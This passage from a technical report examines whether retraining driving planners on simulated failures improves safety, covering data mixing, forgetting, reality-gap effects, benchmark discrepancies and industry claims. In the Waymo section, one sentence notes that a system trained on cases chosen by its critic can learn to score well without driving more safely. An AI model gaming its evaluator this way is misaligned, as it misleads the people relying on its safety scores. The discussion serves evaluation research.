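The most common precaution is to mix failures with ordinary data. Seyam and colleagues kept generated scenes to about 13.6% of the training samples, and SparseDrive's open-loop collision rate on ordinary nuScenes recordings hardly changed, going from 0.094% to 0.088%. But with the three comparison sets, the rate rose to between 0.114% and 0.135%, despite the same proportions and frozen layers. Mixing does not protect a model from every kind of added data. GenBo's rival method also mixed its few new images with the original data, yet the retrained models almost always failed on one track where the original had succeeded in 56% of drives. Results on single tracks varied widely, though.

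There is little evidence about what proportion of the training data should be error-inducing inputs. When Theocharous and colleagues used 48% generated images, SparseDrive's collision rate on ordinary recordings rose by nearly half. The proportion may not be the cause, because their scenes and training recipe also differed from those of Seyam and colleagues. The clearest test is the digit-recognition experiment in *MODE*, where a quarter worked well and 45% led to overfitting.

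Developers also freeze layers, which protects what those layers have learned. Seyam and colleagues froze the perception layers but did not test a version without freezing, so the benefit is unknown. Freezing is not enough by itself, since the 2021 gesture network lost 26.5 points of accuracy even though the researchers retrained only its last few layers.

A related method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Mao and colleagues describe it as causing less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but on the model where they report both, retention was 64.6% with LoRA and 64.3% without it. LoRA also lowered the score on traffic questions from 28.7 to 22.3. Their own method also leaves the original model unchanged, but switches between several small add-ons depending on the scene. It retained 79.0% and raised the traffic score to 41.0.

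Another precaution is to stop training early. When Zhang and colleagues trained UniAD against pixel attacks, its L2 error under attack fell from 2.43 metres to 1.72 after three epochs, and only to 1.68 after five. Stopping after three epochs saved two days of computing with little loss of robustness. The paper does not report the error on ordinary images after each epoch, so it doesn't show whether stopping early also protected ordinary driving.

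Stopping training too early can harm ordinary driving. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes a planner whose original training data contained no scenes in which the vehicle ahead stopped. The researchers trained it further on 162 pairs of better and worse paths from dangerous scenes and 1,500 pairs from ordinary driving. After two of the eight epochs, the planner broke comfort limits in seven of 30 ordinary scenes (23.3%). The paper reports that ordinary comfort was intact by the end of training. By contrast, SparseDrive performed best after two epochs in the experiment by Theocharous and colleagues. Developers therefore need to check each saved version on both ordinary and dangerous scenes instead of relying on a fixed number of epochs.

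With the same planner, protecting comfort can limit safety. Its preferred paths never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, while the vehicle ahead could brake at about 9.8. If both vehicles brake at these rates from 15 metres per second, the one ahead stops in about 11 metres and the planner's car in about 28. The planner's car must therefore start at least 17 metres behind to avoid a collision, even with no reaction delay. After training, the planner still failed about 51% of these braking tests.

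### How much harm would cancel the benefit?

Suppose dangerous situations make up a share p of driving, and retraining cuts the failure rate in them by g. If the failure rate in ordinary situations rises by h, the overall rate changes by (1 − p)h − pg. Retraining makes the model more reliable only if:

h < pg / (1 − p)

Unusual driving makes up roughly 0.03% of Waymo's logs, and targeted scenes improved SparseDrive's results by 15.8 percentage points. If 0.03% of trips were dangerous and retraining cut the crash rate on those trips by 15.8 percentage points, a million trips would include 300 dangerous ones, and retraining would prevent about 47 crashes. One extra crash in every 21,000 ordinary trips, an increase of about 0.005 percentage points, would cancel that benefit.

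In the matching nuScenes test, SparseDrive's collision rate varied by 0.020 points between training runs, about four times the limit. The drop from 0.094% to 0.088% therefore doesn't rule out an increase large enough to cancel the benefit. This arithmetic is only illustrative because the 15.8 points refer to the share of test runs with a collision, while the nuScenes rate is an average over predicted time steps. It also applies the 0.03% to trips, although Waymo's figure comes from miles driven.

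The limit rises with the share of driving that counts as dangerous. If that share were 1%, the limit would be about 0.16 points, which is large enough to measure. But a definition of "dangerous" broad enough to cover 1% of driving would include many mild conflicts, where retraining would probably prevent fewer crashes.

If about 0.1% of ordinary trips ended in a crash, a developer would need roughly six million independent trips with each model to reliably detect a rise of 0.005 percentage points by the usual statistical standards. Running both models on the same simulated trips and counting only those where the outcome changes would usually require fewer trips. It would also reveal regression faults, which a comparison of average crash rates can hide.

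## Do gains found in simulation carry over to real roads?

Some gains carry over, but the evidence is stronger for recognising objects than for avoiding crashes. In a 2024 experiment, retraining on simulated failures made a network better at finding cars in real street photographs. The large reductions in planner collisions were measured in simulators, where even the baseline collision rates are uncertain. Two 2026 papers report rates of 28.0% and 52.7% for the planner SparseDrive on the same benchmark before any retraining.

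### Four parts of the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between simulated and real driving in how the images look, how the car moves, how other road users behave, and how often each situation occurs. Each of these differences can make the gain from retraining larger or smaller in simulation than on the road.

If rendering leaves a faint blur around the dangerous vehicle in every generated training scene, a planner could learn to brake whenever it sees the blur. It would then do well in tests with the same blur, but the habit would be useless on real roads. Seyam et al. and Theocharous et al. reduced this risk by rendering their training scenes with different software than NeuroNCAP uses for its tests. However, the training and test scenes all came from nuScenes recordings, so the results don't show what would happen with other cameras or in other cities.

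Poorly rendered images can also hide a gain that would appear on real roads. In the emergencies that Theocharous and colleagues generated for testing, SparseDrive detected the inserted vehicle in 99.5% of observations at 5 to 15 metres, but in only 71.8% at 25 to 35 metres. Distant vehicles are harder to detect in real images too, so rendering may explain only part of the drop. If it does contribute, a planner that reacts too late in the simulator might react in time on the road.

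A crash that retraining prevents in simulation may only become milder on a real road if the simulator models the car's brakes inaccurately. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which takes about 14 metres to stop it. The model starts braking 12 metres from an obstacle before retraining and 16 metres from it afterwards. In a simulator with instant brakes, retraining prevents the crash. If the real brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels 4.5 metres before it begins to slow. It then hits the obstacle in both cases, at 10.2 metres per second before retraining and 6.4 afterwards. Conversely, if the simulator's brakes are weaker than the real car's, the simulation could still show a crash that retraining would prevent on the road.

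The labels can contain the same kind of error. Theocharous and colleagues acknowledge that their program for computing escape paths does not fully model how a car moves. A planner trained on these paths might attempt a swerve that a real car could not make at speed.

The other vehicle in NeuroNCAP never reacts, whereas a real driver who had drifted into the wrong lane would often notice and steer back. The original planner would then crash less often on real roads than in the test, leaving fewer crashes for retraining to prevent. A real driver's reaction can also cause an evasive manoeuvre to fail, for example when both cars swerve towards the same side of the road.

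Whether retraining helps can depend on the mix of situations. NeuroNCAP gives equal weight to stationary, frontal and side scenarios. When Theocharous and colleagues fine-tuned the planner UniAD, its collision rate fell by 10.0 percentage points in stationary scenarios but rose by 3.8 in frontal and 1.6 in side scenarios, so the average fell by 1.5 points. If 80% of real emergencies involved a stationary vehicle and the other two types made up 10% each, the same changes would lower the collision rate by 7.5 points. If only 10% involved a stationary vehicle and the other two types made up 45% each, the rate would rise by 1.4 points.

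### A small car and its simulated copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured how well failures in a simulator match those of a physical car. They compared a Donkey Car, an open-source vehicle one sixteenth the size of a real car, with a simulated copy. Both drove at up to 5 km/h around the same 11-metre track, with no other traffic. The researchers matched the cameras, the steering range and the appearance of the track.

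The researchers trained three steering models, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, separately for each environment, using 30 laps of human driving from that environment. All six trained networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then altered the camera images during driving, using 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They also tried an attack that adds the same pattern to each image to push the steering to one side.

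On unaltered images, the steering angles of the physical and simulated cars were statistically indistinguishable, but their positions on the track differed significantly. Comparing steering angles alone would not have revealed this difference. The physical car followed a rougher path with more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that its camera images were noisier and that its steering took time to respond to commands.

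The table adds up the results for the three models. It shows how many one-lap runs each car completed without leaving the track.

| Change to the images | Runs per car | Completed, simulated car | Completed, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution or distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |
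| All corruptions | 285 | 88 | 79 |
| Attack | 36 | 4 | 14 |

With corrupted images, the physical car failed slightly more often than the simulated one, in 206 runs compared with 197, but its failures were more serious. It left the track and could not return in 191 runs, compared with 152 for the simulated car. The attack was less effective on the physical car, which failed in 22 of 36 runs, compared with 32 for the simulated car. Stocco and colleagues explain that real images are harder to attack because they vary more than a simulator's clean images.

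Because of these differences, simulator results can overstate or understate how much retraining would help a physical car. If retraining removed every failure under attack, the failure rate would fall by 89 percentage points in the simulator but only 61 on the physical car. Removing every failure caused by changes in brightness, contrast and saturation would lower the rate by 60 points in the simulator and 84 on the car. A developer who chose training images by their failure rate in the simulator would therefore give too much priority to attacks and too little to lighting.

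The study included no retraining on the failures, so it doesn't show whether retraining would fix them on the physical car. Kumar's 2022 experiment did include retraining for a small physical car, but its result was about sign reading rather than steering.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance in training, because the two cars used networks with different weights. Most of the attack result comes from Chauffeur, which failed in eight of 12 attacked runs in the simulator and in none on the physical car, whereas DAVE-2 failed every time in both. The researchers added the corruptions digitally in both environments, so the physical tests involved a real car and camera but no real fog or rain.

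### From simulated failures to real photographs

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, retrained a network on simulated failures and tested it on real photographs. The network performs semantic segmentation, which means that it labels each pixel of an image as car, road, building and so on. The researchers measured how well it found cars with this formula:

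IoU = correct car pixels / (correct car pixels + false car pixels + missed car pixels)

IoU stands for intersection over union, and a perfect score is 1. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network finds 900 of them, misses 100, and labels 100 pixels of road as car, the IoU is 900 / (900 + 100 + 100), or about 0.82.

The DESIGNATE method searches for camera positions and directions in a simulated town. For each one, the simulator produces a map that labels what each pixel shows, and a generative network turns the map into a realistic street image. The search favours images that differ from those already found and in which the network under test is poor at finding cars. Because the map provides the labels, nobody has to label the images by hand.

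The label is wrong if the generative network leaves out a car that appears on the map. The researchers therefore discarded an image if the IoU was more than 0.1 lower on the realistic version than on the plain simulator version. This filter may also have removed some real failures. They found that wrong labels are a serious risk when they tested TACTIC, an earlier method that changes the weather in existing photographs. Its rain and daytime snow images contained no visible cars, but the labels still marked where the cars had been.

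Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 generated images to the 2,975 training photographs in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 European cities. They retrained the network ten times with each kind of added image and tested it on 500 other Cityscapes photographs. They repeated the experiment with a much cruder simulator and a network that recognises rocks, sand and soil in photographs of Mars. The table shows the median IoU on real photographs, for cars in Cityscapes and averaged over all terrain types for Mars.

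| Added training images | Cityscapes | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| None, but longer training | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Random, made realistic | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Found by search, plain simulator images | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Found by search, made realistic | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The full method raised the median for cars by 0.08, though longer training alone could explain 0.02 of that. It also did better than training on the same number of random realistic images, so the search for failures helped on real photographs. The worst results improved most. The original network scored 0 on at least 5% of the photographs, while the retrained network scored 0.34 or more on 95% of them. No other training set achieved this.

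The value of realistic images is less clear. Random realistic images did slightly worse on Cityscapes than plain simulator images chosen by search. Plain images gave a median of 0.87 and realistic ones 0.86 with DeepJanus, which searches for pairs of similar images where the network succeeds on one and fails on the other. Attaoui and colleagues conclude that plain simulator images are less effective for retraining, but this holds only for their own search method.

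Realism may matter more when the simulator is crude. On Mars, training on the plain images found by DESIGNATE's search did slightly worse than training longer with no new images, while training on the realistic versions did much better. With DeepJanus, however, training on either kind reached 0.50.

The test also favours the method because the generative network learned from Cityscapes photographs, so its images already had the colours, streets and camera angle of the test photographs. The gain might be smaller with another camera or on another continent. A higher IoU also does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. In nearly all of SparseDrive's collisions in NeuroNCAP, the model had already detected the other vehicle, so finding more of that vehicle's pixels would probably not have prevented many of the collisions.

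### Rebuilding real drives as training scenes

Planners need video of dangerous situations. One way to keep it realistic is to rebuild a recorded street in 3D and change what happens there. Theocharous and colleagues took about an hour to rebuild each street and about three minutes to produce each further emergency on it.

Several other projects take a similar approach. Theocharous and colleagues describe World Engine (2026), which finds events in real driving logs where a planner is likely to fail, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and varies how the other road users behave. The planner then trains in these scenes using reinforcement learning. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced SceneCrafter, which generates varied interactive traffic to help planners cope with new situations. Unlike CriticalScenes, SceneCrafter doesn't deliberately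 put vehicles on a collision course.

SimScale (2026) trains planners on a mixture of real driving and 147,000 simulated scenes. Seyam and colleagues describe these as recovery scenes reconstructed from recorded drives, and credit the method with making planners more robust. In their own comparison, recovery scenes inspired by SimScale reduced collisions by only 2.8 to 4.2 percentage points. That is weak evidence about SimScale itself, because they used 50 scenes rather than 147,000.

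These methods reduce different parts of the reality gap. Events from real logs help keep the training mix realistic because they actually happened, but a fleet may never have recorded some of the most dangerous situations. Emergencies built from ordinary recordings can cover them, but may include situations that almost never occur.

The choice of how to produce the images involves a similar trade-off. A reconstruction looks convincing near the recording car's path but has gaps where the cameras captured nothing, so a planner that swerves in an emergency may receive its worst images at that moment. Waymo (2026) reports that its generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, keeps images consistent even on a new route. But Theocharous and colleagues point out that generative models can produce false details, which is a problem when the training label depends on exactly where another vehicle is.

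### One planner, two collision rates

Before retraining SparseDrive, Theocharous and colleagues measured a collision rate of 52.7% on NeuroNCAP, while Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0%. Fine-tuning lowered the rate in Theocharous and colleagues' tests to 28.2%, so their retrained planner crashed about as often as Seyam and colleagues' original planner.

Neither paper explains the difference. The published figures show that both collision rates weight stationary, frontal and side scenarios equally, so the difference does not come from how the rates were averaged.

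Most of the difference between the overall collision rates comes from the stationary scenarios. Theocharous and colleagues report that SparseDrive hit the stationary vehicle in 56.3% of runs. Seyam and colleagues give only an average score for these scenarios, 4.935 out of 5. A run with a collision loses at least one point, so the average loss of 0.065 points means that SparseDrive crashed in at most 6.5% of their stationary runs. This gap of about 50 percentage points accounts for at least two thirds of the overall difference.

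A difference in the software around the planner could produce this pattern. In the tests by Ljungbergh and colleagues, the correction step that moves UniAD's path away from detected vehicles prevented most of its collisions with stationary vehicles but few of its other collisions. Seyam and colleagues ran SparseDrive with its released weights and its own processing steps unchanged. Theocharous and colleagues don't specify whether they left out a similar step, which could explain much of the gap. Different versions of the planner or the benchmark could also be responsible.

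The UniAD results are a partial check on the benchmark. Theocharous and colleagues measured a collision rate of 66.7% for the original planner, close to the 68.7% that Ljungbergh and colleagues found with the correction step. The copy of NeuroNCAP used by Theocharous and colleagues therefore seems to work much like the original, so the way they ran SparseDrive is a more likely cause than the benchmark. Seyam and colleagues did not test UniAD, so their setup can't be checked this way.

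Comparisons within each paper are still meaningful if the researchers tested the planner the same way before and after retraining, but comparisons between papers are not. Comparing the original rate from Theocharous and colleagues with the retrained rate from Seyam and colleagues would show a fall from 52.7% to 12.2%, a reduction of 77%. Swapping the papers would give 28.0% before retraining and 28.2% after, as if retraining had done nothing.

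The size of the benefit on real roads is also uncertain. A planner that already avoids most stationary vehicles has little to learn from training scenes about them. If the version of SparseDrive in a real car behaved like the one with a 28.0% collision rate, most of the large gain that Theocharous and colleagues found in stationary scenarios could disappear.

Testing on several benchmarks would show which gains depend on one simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents an open driving model tested on six benchmarks with the same weights. It notes that earlier fully open models, including DiffusionDrive, either used only one benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each. Seyam et al. and Theocharous et al. ran their closed-loop tests only on NeuroNCAP, so neither study shows whether its improvement would hold in a different simulator.

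### What Waymo and Mobileye say about their training

Waymo and Mobileye both describe ways to prepare driving systems for rare situations. Waymo's World Model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional worlds. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, and the model generates matching camera images and lidar readings. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a lorry blocking the road and an elephant. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo trains its driving system on these simulated worlds.

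Waymo's announcement does not compare a driving system trained on these scenes with one trained without them. The most unusual scenes would also be hard to check, since there are few real lidar recordings of tornadoes to compare them with. Waymo considers simulations from ordinary dashcam video the most realistic because they start from real footage. Even for these, the model has to infer the lidar readings, which a dashcam doesn't record.

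According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's automated Critic checks for poor driving both in simulation and in the millions of miles its cars drive on roads each week. If retraining made a particular mistake rarer in simulation, Waymo could see whether it also became rarer on the road. The result would be more convincing if Waymo didn't also use the Critic to choose the training cases, since a system can learn to score well with its critic without driving more safely.

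Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, comes closer to repeatedly finding failures and retraining on them. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two tools. Meteor looks for recurring failures in millions of hours of recordings and suggests a cause, for example that the model fails to detect pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches the recordings for similar scenes and checks whether the model fails on those too. If so, the scenes become training data. Genario generates more examples with different lighting, weather and positions.

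Checking a suspected failure against real recordings helps address the reality gap, because a failure that recurs in real footage can't be caused by poor rendering. This check doesn't rule out poor rendering in the variations that Genario generates.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, explain the reasoning behind Meteor. Ordinary training reduces the average error, so rare failures have little influence. Suppose a fallen motorcyclist appears in one image in 100,000 and the model always fails on it, with an error of 1, while its average error on other images is 0.01. The motorcyclist then contributes only about 0.1% of the total error, and training has little reason to correct the failure. They propose a different objective:

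min over θ of max over s of (average error of the model on variations of situation s)

As in adversarial training, θ is the model's weights, but the inner search is for the worst type of situation, s, instead of the worst change to the pixels. Each s must be a situation that can be described in words, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road. Averaging over many variations keeps a single mislabelled image from dominating training.

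They also argue that just collecting more data is too slow. If error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.1, cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.000001 would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data and a model larger by the same factor. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on this trend holding over an enormous range. The argument supports targeted training in general but isn't evidence of how well Meteor works.

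The objective also doesn't account for how often each situation occurs. If the model did worse with an aeroplane on the road than with a group of pedestrians leaving a bus, training would concentrate on the aeroplane, even though the pedestrians are far more common. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who give both examples, intend this because they consider a car unsafe if it always fails in a certain situation, however rare. But training could then improve the worst case without making the car more reliable in the traffic it actually meets. Neither of Mobileye's accounts gives figures for a model before and after this training, in rare situations or ordinary ones.

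### Why fleet safety records don't settle the question

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company cites its safety data as evidence that its methods work. These data can show how safe the whole service is, but not how much training on failures contributed. The cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate safety system that checks each planned path before the car follows it. If the crash rate fell after an update, any of these could be the reason, as could a change in where or when the cars drove.

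To isolate the effect of training on failures, the company would need to compare two versions of the driving software, one trained on failures and the other on the same amount of other data. It would assign them at random to identical cars in the same area. If the ordinary version had one serious crash per million miles, an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction at the usual 5% significance level would require each version to drive about 47 million miles. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1.5 billion miles per version.

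A company could get an answer sooner by counting near-collisions or sudden braking, which happen much more often than crashes. It would first have to show that these events predict crashes, because a model trained on emergencies may brake suddenly more often without being less safe, or have fewer near-collisions simply because it drives more slowly.
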